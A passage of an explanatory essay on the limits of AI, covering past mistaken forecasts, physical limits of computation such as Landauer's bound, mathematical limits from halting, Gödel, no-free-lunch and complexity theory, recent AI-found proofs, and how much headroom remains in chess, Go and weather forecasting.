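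Muehlhauser still considers Dreyfus largely right about the methods of the 1960s. Dreyfus had written that further progress would need computers "of an entirely different sort", and cited the mathematician Claude Shannon's idea of a machine whose individual parts have no simple, easily described function. Neural networks fit that description fairly well, but they run on ordinary digital computers. Dreyfus therefore mistook a limit of hand-written rules for a limit of digital computers. In his 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert similarly accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm would work because he could not imagine how one could.

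After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, some observers noted that it was bad at long tasks, such as "large-scale engineering projects" or a series of novels with lots of foreshadowing, and that it did not seem to pursue goals. MIRI argues that these weaknesses were connected, because anyone who works on a long project has to foresee obstacles, adapt to them and keep going. If so, the weaknesses would last only until developers trained models to persist, and MIRI already saw more persistence in o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024.

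Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026, AI had rewritten Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, in a different programming language in under two weeks. This was a large engineering project, though the existing program already defined what the new one had to do. It is harder to say whether AI can now plan a good series of novels, because there is no comparable test for foreshadowing. The observers had described ChatGPT accurately, but anyone who thought its weakness at engineering was a permanent limit of language models was proved wrong within about four years.

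### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists have a poor record too. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music that critics valued. Deep Blue did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be making science advance explosively by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in 1994, give or take ten years.

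Simon's most famous forecast was that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and finds it milder in context. Simon expected people to keep doing the work in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. So he did not think machines would necessarily take every job they could do.

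Simon's and Good's forecasts were also more optimistic than those of most experts. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. A majority still expected human-level AI by 2022.

Muehlhauser warns that collections of old forecasts may be heavily biased. About 70% of the 65 forecasts he examined came from three groups: the earliest AI researchers, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Lists of supposed limits have another problem. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, a LessWrong discussion of Dreyfus, points out that "never" is testable but "ever" isn't. One success refutes the claim that AI will never do something, but no number of failures can prove it. Unless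 a limit has been proved mathematically, the record can show only whether AI has passed it yet, and people mostly retell the cases where it has, so such a list can't be used to work out how often claimed limits turn out to be real.

The cases do show that people can understand a task very well and still be wrong about what future methods will achieve. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five predictions, including Dreyfus's, and found that experts were generally overconfident and that their estimates of when AI would arrive were unreliable. These findings support the advice not to assume a ceiling much more than they support Yudkowsky's forecast.

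How long a limit lasts can matter as much as whether it is real. A translator who began work in 1960 and trusted Bar-Hillel could have had a full career before Bar-Hillel was proved wrong, but a programmer who trusted the early verdict on ChatGPT had only a few years before that verdict was wrong too.

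## What physics allows

Unlike the limits that Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus announced, physical limits apply to computers of every design. They concern how much heat a computer gives off, how fast it can work, how much it can store and how quickly signals can cross it.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical step in a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, corrected this in 1961 by showing that only steps that erase information must give off heat. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd explains that the laws of physics preserve information at the level of particles, so the information in an erased bit passes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

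The minimum energy for erasing one bit is

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to roughly 3 × 10^-21 joules. One joule, about the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, therefore pays for some 3 × 10^20 erasures.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, uses this figure to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. An arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it loses at least 8 bits. The estimate uses 10 bits to cover intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips at the time managed about 10^13, leaving a gap of roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3 million.

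The gap is about the same today. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre equipped with its Vera Rubin system, which is now in full production, can perform 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second. That is 7 × 10^12 per joule, or 6.6 orders of magnitude below the limit. This efficiency looks lower than Forethought's 2025 figure because Forethought used a round number and NVIDIA's figure is for the power of a whole site. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 45 years.

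Today's type of chip would probably stop improving much sooner. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, say that a transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably. Even a very efficient 4-bit multiplier has to switch about 30 transistors for each operation and charge the wires between them, which probably takes more energy than switching the transistors. Their central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip in 2023, though anything from 40 to 1,000 times would be unsurprising. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement will take about 16 years.

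This also limits how cheap computing can get. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years costs about $3,000. If hardware became free and chips reached the 200-fold limit, the same work would cost about $15. After that, it could get cheaper only if energy did.

### Speed, storage and signals

Energy also limits speed. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system with average energy *E* needs at least *h*/(4*E*) of time to reach a state that is fully distinguishable from its present one, where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Ng (2008) repeats the proof in *Spacetime foam*. A quantum state combines components of different energies, and each component turns like a clock hand at a speed proportional to its energy. The state has fully changed when the hands point in directions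 that cancel out, which takes a long time if the energy is low. One joule allows at most 6 × 10^33 changes a second.

Lloyd applied this formula to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. He assumed it could use all the energy in its mass, which by Einstein's *E* = *mc*² is 9 × 10^16 joules. The result is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, whether the computer does them one after another or in parallel. In the 1960s, the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a similar limit from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. His limit was *c*²/*h*, or 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram, which is a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Physicists have largely disputed his derivation, according to the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017).

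The limit on storage comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who found in 1981 that a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

bits, where *ħ* is *h*/2π and *c* is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre, that is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Black holes reach this bound, but ordinary matter falls far short of it. Lloyd estimated his computer's memory at about 10^31 bits, by counting the states that radiation filling the litre could be in.

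The memory of such a machine would be at more than half a billion degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion produced an error, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the entire output of the Sun. Lloyd also describes a less extreme version, in which each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter stores one bit. It could perform about 10^40 operations a second, but if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, it would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Heat therefore limits ordinary computers long before the quantum speed limit does.

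The speed limit is also less secure because it assumes that every operation takes the computer to a fully distinguishable new state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes quantum computers that pass through only about three such states, however many operations they perform. At any moment the computer is spread over many steps of its calculation, so the timing of each step is very uncertain, but the steps still have a definite order. The speed can then grow without limit relative to the energy. Jordan doubts that the universe permits unlimited speed, and it is an open question whether such a computer could cope with noise. A firm limit needs further assumptions, such as how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals travel.

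No signal travels faster than light, which covers 16 centimetres in one cycle of an H100's clock. Designers can tolerate the resulting delay if they can split the work into parts that rarely need to communicate, but it is a more serious obstacle for calculations in which each step depends on the one before.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased none could avoid it. Most computers erase information constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three different pairs of inputs produce 0, so nobody can tell from a 0 which pair went in.

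A Toffoli gate has three inputs. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two, and because the gate preserves those two, it can also run backwards. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. The energy for each step can come from a store such as a battery and return to it afterwards. Engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than conventional ones, though they still give off some.

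Correcting an error still erases information, so the minimum heat would depend on the computer's error rate. With one error per billion operations, the minimum would be about a billion times lower than if every operation erased a bit. That would raise the energy limit far above 3 × 10^19 operations per joule but leave the limits on speed, storage and signals unchanged. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of this is achievable. Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their calculation because engineers would have to redesign the devices substantially.

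### How much room is left

Forethought combines chip efficiency with two other sources of growth in effective compute, better software and more chips. It sets aside regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | Judgment about how much better than a brain a program could learn |
| Chip technology | 6, of which 2 with present kinds of chip | Physics for the cost of an erasure, judgment for the number of erasures per operation |
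| Chip production on Earth | 5 | Physics for the sunlight, judgment for the share that chips could use |
| Chip production in space | 9 more | Physics for the Sun's output, speculation about collecting it |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call their work "a rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

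More than half of the Earth-based total comes from software, the part of the estimate that physics constrains least. The software estimate starts from a guess that a person's brain performs 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. A model trained with 10^29 operations would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, if its operations were as useful as the brain's. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning and takes the midpoint of the resulting range. The added range comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which lists seven possible gains.

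| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for each connection in the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
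| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 9 × 10^13, or 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of this range was too high and might count some gains twice, so they used their judgment to cut it to 10 orders of magnitude, a reduction by a factor of 10,000. The largest item on the list is also doubtful. It applies a rule of thumb for language models, about 20 pieces of data per connection, to a brain that has some 10^14 connections and takes in perhaps one piece of data a second. Nobody knows whether brains follow that rule. Davidson and Houlden admit that their total is far larger than any gain on record. The best-documented gain is about a hundredfold in three years.

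Forethought's estimate for chip production is easier to check. At the time, AI used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. If that share rose a hundredfold and solar power on Earth increased the energy supply 3,000-fold, AI would have 300,000 times as much energy. Collecting everything the Sun emits would multiply that by another billion, but it would require something like a Dyson sphere, a vast structure built around the Sun. Genewein and colleagues include Dyson spheres among the things that even superintelligence might not be able to build. A signal would also take more than 16 minutes to cross a ring of computers as wide as Earth's orbit.

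Forethought's Earth-based limit on effective compute is 23 orders of magnitude above the current level. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach that limit in 23 years. Shortages of money, data or good ways to evaluate AI may well slow this growth long before then.

### From operations to ability

Physics gives no reason to expect AI to stop at human level. The brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10^15 operations per second, a rough estimate, it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, only several times as many as Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware. At Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, a 20-watt computer could perform about 600,000 times as many operations per second as that estimate for the brain.

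Brains seem to be much closer to the limits of their own materials. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin explains that nerve fibres thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres become so noisy that they send signals by accident, and that the fibres in the cortex are already close to this size. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling the width doubles the energy use and adds only about 40% to the speed. Unlike engineers, who can change materials when they reach a limit like this, evolution has to keep working with neurons. Even so, Laughlin doubts that the brain faces a hard limit like the speed of light, and instead expects each addition to achieve less than the last.

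Diminishing returns could affect machines too, because extra operations do not improve decisions at any fixed rate. If each move in a game multiplies the possible positions by 30, a program that examines every position needs a million times the computing power to look about four moves further ahead. Genewein and colleagues think it is impossible to say definitively how capability will grow with effective compute. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much compute as the last, increasing compute tenfold a year produces only steady progress, whereas if capability is proportional to compute, it also grows tenfold a year.

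A better method can matter more than any number of operations. A computer with the mass of Earth, working at Bremermann's limit, would need more than 10^71 years to try every possible 512-bit encryption key. But if the cipher had a serious flaw, an ordinary computer might break it in an afternoon. Physical limits can be used to calculate how many keys a computer can try, but not whether a shortcut exists. Mathematicians have defined a formal upper bound on intelligence, but counting operations does not show how close a real machine could come to it.

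Computing power cannot speed up experiments on living things, such as drug trials. If breeding a better variety of wheat takes eight months of analysis and four months of growing, unlimited computing power could shorten the project from twelve months to four. An accurate simulation of the plant might shorten it further, but biologists would probably need years of field measurements to build one.

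## What mathematics rules out

### The highest possible score

The formal upper bound on intelligence comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are among the co-authors of the DeepMind report. In 2007 they proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its average reward across every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment here is a world together with a task, so it includes rules for what happens when the agent acts and for how many points it gets. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent *π* is

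*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over all computable environments *μ*. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simple environments therefore count most. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

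AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, weighted as in the formula. After each observation, it shifts weight away from the environments in which that observation was unlikely. It then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over the environments that are still possible.

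A small version of the problem shows why no agent can beat this. On each of ten days, a prize worth one point is behind one of two doors, and only three worlds are possible.

| World | Weight | Points for the best overall plan | Points for always opening the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize always on the left | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Prize always on the right | 0.3 | 9 | 10 |
| Prize alternates, starting on the left | 0.1 | 9 | 5 |
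| Weighted average | | 9.6 | 3.5 |

The best plan is to open the left door on the first day and, if it is empty, open the right door every day after that. If the prize is behind the left door, the agent opens that door again on the second day, and starts alternating if it is empty. A specialist that always opens the right door does better in one world but much worse on average. AIXI follows the best overall plan for infinitely many worlds, so it has the maximum score by construction.

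Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's score. To find the shortest program that simulates an environment, a computer would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for ever, and no general method can identify which ones. Programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence.

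Another objection to the measure is that it averages over all computable worlds, when what matters is how an agent performs in ours. Most of those worlds contain no hospitals, languages or people, and an agent designed for this one might do better here than its score suggests. The DeepMind report accepts that a specialised model can beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. Theorists could restrict the average to worlds like ours, but they would then have to make assumptions about what our world is like. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the shortest program for each world. If translating between two languages takes 100 bits, a world's weight can differ between them by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. The choice of language doesn't affect some of the theory's results in the limit, but it could change which of two real agents ranks higher.

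The maximum applies to both people and machines, because the score depends only on what an agent does. It does not establish a ceiling near human level, because nobody can compute people's scores.

### Questions that no program can settle

Nobody can compute AIXI, because of the halting problem. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program, *H*, existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program, *D*. *D* would take the text of any program and use *H* to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. *D* would then run for ever if *H* output "stops", and stop if *H* output "runs for ever". When *D* was given its own text, *H*'s output about *D* would be wrong in either case, so *H* cannot exist.

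Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. If a program can list a consistent set of axioms, and those axioms are strong enough for basic arithmetic, then some arithmetical statement can be neither proved nor refuted from them. A version of this follows from Turing's proof. If a reliable set of such axioms could settle whether any given program stops, a computer could go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it reached the answer. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

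*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) uses both results to argue that an AI agent cannot work out, for every chaotic system, how far ahead its own predictions will hold. The paper only sketches its proofs, and even if they are right, the agent could still work this out for many particular systems.

The theorems on halting and provability also rule out a method that works in every case, but they leave most individual cases open. For example, a programmer can write a program that stops only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Nobody knew whether such a program would ever stop until November 2026, when an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis showed that it never will.

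Some philosophers have nevertheless used Gödel's theorem to argue that minds can do something machines cannot. J. R. Lucas published the argument in 1961. For any machine that proves theorems, there is an arithmetical sentence, *G*, that is true exactly when the machine cannot prove *G*. A consistent machine cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true. A person can follow this reasoning and see that *G* is true, so Lucas concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994, and suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate.

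The standard reply to Lucas is that his reasoning shows only that *G* is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, the person must also know that the machine is consistent. Nobody has shown that people can know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mind, and people have been wrong about much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

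Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent reasoners, and people are also not known to be consistent. Language models contradict themselves, so the theorem does not apply to them in any simple way either. Turing argued more generally in 1950 that critics had proved limits for machines but only asserted that people were free of them. Penrose's physics could still turn out to be right, which would exempt people from these limits, but there is no good evidence for it. Even then, the theorems would show only that each machine misses some truths, not that it misses any that a working mathematician has found or is likely to look for.

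### Why no learner is best at everything

People also sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorems against general intelligence. David Wolpert proved these theorems in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. They show that every method of learning or search performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

For example, a program might see nine digits, each a zero or a one, and have to predict the tenth. If every sequence of ten is equally likely, the tenth digit is as likely to be a zero as a one, whatever the first nine were. A program that expects patterns to continue will therefore be right half the time on average, and so will one that expects them to break or one that guesses at random.

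Real sequences, such as sunrises or the symptoms of measles, have patterns that tend to continue. Without such patterns, nobody could learn anything. The theorems show that any learner succeeds because its assumptions suit its surroundings. Those assumptions come partly from evolution in people, and from design and training in AI systems. The theorems apply to human learners too, and they can't place a ceiling at human level, because a physicist, a language model and a coin toss all get the same score when all environments have equal weight. Legg and Hutter's score avoids this by giving simple environments more weight, which is itself an assumption about the world.

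### Hard in the worst case

Other problems are solvable in principle but may take too long. In 3-SAT, a computer gets a list of conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*" and has to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies all of them. Checking one choice takes an instant, but with 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10^30 choices.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose answers it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a quick method for it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP, including breaking most codes and finding any proof that is not too long. Most experts believe that no such method exists, meaning that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

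A proof that P ≠ NP would constrain AI less than it might seem, because it would concern the hardest cases of each problem as the cases get larger. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?*, write that solvers have become so good that people rarely meet a case the software can't solve unless they look for one. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), they ask what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. The post quotes a 2022 article in which Fortnow said AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of his proofs, but less than five years later AI was finding the proofs as well.

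Good approximations are not always available, though. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, guaranteeing even a slightly better answer than a standard technique does is as hard as solving NP-complete problems exactly. One example is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard technique always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and if P ≠ NP, no quick method can guarantee more. This limit applies to guarantees that cover every network, and engineers can often do better on the networks they actually have.

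These limits depend on the size and structure of the problem, not on who is solving it. A person with a pencil struggles with a few dozen variables, while software routinely handles many thousands, so human ability is far below the point where these limits start to matter.

### A barrier that turned out not to exist

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger version of P ≠ NP that computer scientists have often assumed, proved false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. If *c* were 0.1, this minimum would double with every ten extra variables.

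OpenAI announced an AI-found algorithm that beats this for every possible *c*, and Anthropic then released its own. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both companies had their results checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and Fortnow and Gasarch described the hypothesis as refuted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

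The new running time is 2 to the power of roughly *n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*). To refute the hypothesis, the ratio of that exponent to *n* has to fall towards zero, which it does, but extremely slowly. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, the ratio is 0.66 when *n* is 2^100, a number with 31 digits, and is still 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000.

This makes the algorithms useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) puts the threshold for a family of such methods at about 2^6,000 variables or more, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

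Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds assumed the hypothesis. One of these bounds concerned Cluster Editing, the task of dividing a network into tight groups by adding or removing at most *k* links. It ruled out any algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in *k*, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now provides one. Brunner and colleagues show that theorists can keep most of their usual method by assuming a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which is also unproved but which the new algorithms do not contradict.

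The evidence for such assumptions had never been very direct. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) includes a two-year-old draft on why theorists believed P ≠ NP and two similar conjectures. The first reason it gives for each is that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, though it adds that this is not mathematical evidence. Bar-Hillel had reasoned similarly about translation. A forecaster who cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2025 as a limit on AI would have been wrong about the mathematics, but the limit would still hold for every computer that anyone will build.

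### A limit that AI proved

A month later, AI proved that a different barrier is real. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, or matrix. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses the grid with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. To get the determinant, you multiply three numbers at a time, one from each row and column, then add some of the products and subtract the others, which gives 0. To get the permanent, you add all the products, which gives 450.

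Written out in full, the determinant and the permanent of a 20-by-20 matrix each have 2.4 × 10^18 products. A shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand operations. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. Under his conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent eventually exceeds every fixed power of the matrix's size as the matrix grows.

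Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on November 23, 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs compress the supposed shortcut and then finish with diagonalisation, the type of argument Turing used when he gave *D* its own text. Anthropic's proof shows that an *n*-by-*n* permanent needs at least about *e*^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some constant *c*. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but far more slowly than the number of operations in the best known method, which roughly doubles with each extra row. If *c* were 1, a matrix with a million rows would need at least 2.5 × 10^14 operations, which a leading AI chip could do in seconds. The best known method would need about 2^1,000,000 operations.

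The proof shows that a barrier exists, but not that it is high. It also covers only methods that add and multiply. A program that worked on the numbers' binary digits might still find a shortcut, which is one reason P ≠ NP remains open. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

One of the next day's results applies more directly to AI. As Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, OpenAI proved that the work needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices with the best possible method grows essentially as *n*^(9/4). Doubling *n* makes the work 8 times as large with the method taught in school, and about 4.8 times as large with the best possible one. Most of the computing in today's AI models is matrix multiplication, so AI has proved a limit on its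 own main operation. Neither this limit nor VP ≠ VNP gives people an advantage over AI. A person would struggle to calculate a 6-by-6 permanent, which has 720 products, while a laptop can calculate a 30-by-30 one.

### Can a machine learn to be human-like?

None of these results sets a limit near human level. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), however, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argued that creating human-like or human-level intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable, and that claims about AGI being inevitable in the near future are therefore false.

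In their argument, a developer works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, and she can use any learning method. She must find a program, within a given length limit, that behaves as a person might in new situations. The program only has to do this slightly more often than it would by chance.

The next step uses a problem that computer scientists already believe is intractable. A source produces questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some short program predicts every answer perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to tell which. Building on work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, van Rooij and colleagues take as given that no efficient method can do this unless efficient randomised methods exist for every problem in NP.

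If the developer had an efficient method for her task, she could use it to solve the intractable problem efficiently. She would run the method on examples from this source, then test the returned program on fresh examples. The program would have to beat guessing if a perfect program exists and could not if none exists, so the test would tell her which case she was in. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she can't have such a method.

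Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected that the last step relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. That step requires the developer's method to work on examples from any source, even one constructed to be as difficult as possible. But the developer only needs a method that works on examples of human behaviour, which may be much easier to learn from. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the difficult cases. They would also have to account for the assumptions built into each learning system, which might happen to suit human data.

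Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The derivation uses no facts about people, so replacing human behaviour with the labels on photographs of cats would give the same conclusion. Yet programs have learned to recognise cats. This is the no-free-lunch problem again, because a method that must work for every possible source can't use the patterns in a particular one.

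The argument would also rule out learning that people actually do. A child learns language and manners from examples, which would be impossible if learning from such data were intractable in general. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution gave the child a head start, but developers can also build a head start into a machine. And a machine doesn't need to behave like a person to outperform one, as AlphaZero showed when it learned chess and Go without seeing any human games. The claim could still be true of some human abilities, but proving it would require facts about them that nobody has yet stated mathematically.

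## How much better than people AI can be at particular tasks

Even a perfect AI system could exceed the best human experts only by a task's headroom, which is the gap between what those experts achieve and the best result possible with the same information. This limit varies by task. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because anyone who learns a few rules can force a draw, however intelligent the opponent. Calculation has a great deal, since a laptop can do in seconds what would take a person centuries.

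Experts' scores on a task measure only how well the experts do, so they don't show how much better it is possible to do. Games are the easiest place to see how that could be measured.

### Chess and Go

Chess players have ratings on a scale devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If player A has rating *R*A and player B has rating *R*B, A's expected score per game is

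1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect half a point each, and a player with a 400-point lead expects about 0.91.

The highest chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. The strongest chess programs are rated roughly 3,650 on the main computer lists. That lead of about 770 points means that Carlsen at his best could expect two or three draws and no wins in 100 games. The comparison is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other. In 1997 people and programs were about level, and nothing in the games of that time showed that programs could still gain hundreds of points.

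Draws limit how far the scale can go. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so even a perfect player cannot beat someone who plays well enough to hold the position. If a weaker player draws some games against a perfect one and loses all the others, the gap between them on the scale is limited.

| Games the weaker player draws | Perfect player's average score | Perfect player's rating lead |
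|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 798 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 382 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 191 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 35 |

Today's best chess programs draw almost all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer championships start them from lopsided positions to get decisive results. If the programs would also draw nine games in ten against a perfect player, they are within about 35 Elo points of perfect play. Programs have become much better than people at chess, and they now seem to have very little room left to improve.

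Go has no draws under the usual scoring, so ratings can spread further than in games where draws are common. DeepMind, which developed AlphaGo, rated the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 at 3,739. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, reached 5,185 on the same scale the next year. With that rating gap, the older version would be expected to win about one game in 4,100, and it lost all 100 games the two played.

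A rating is still an average over ordinary opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. It won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones without detecting that the ring was in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games. So AI can be far better than people at a task on average and still fail in situations that a competent person would handle.

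### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Chaos puts a different kind of limit on weather forecasting. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather halfway through, using numbers copied from a printout. The computer had stored one of them as 0.506127, but the printout showed 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other.

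A small error in a chaotic system grows roughly in proportion to its size, so it doubles at regular intervals. Suppose the error in today's measurements is 1% of the size at which a forecast becomes useless, and that it doubles every two days. The forecast becomes useless after 6.6 doublings, or about 13 days. Measurements ten times as accurate would add 3.3 doublings, or almost another week.

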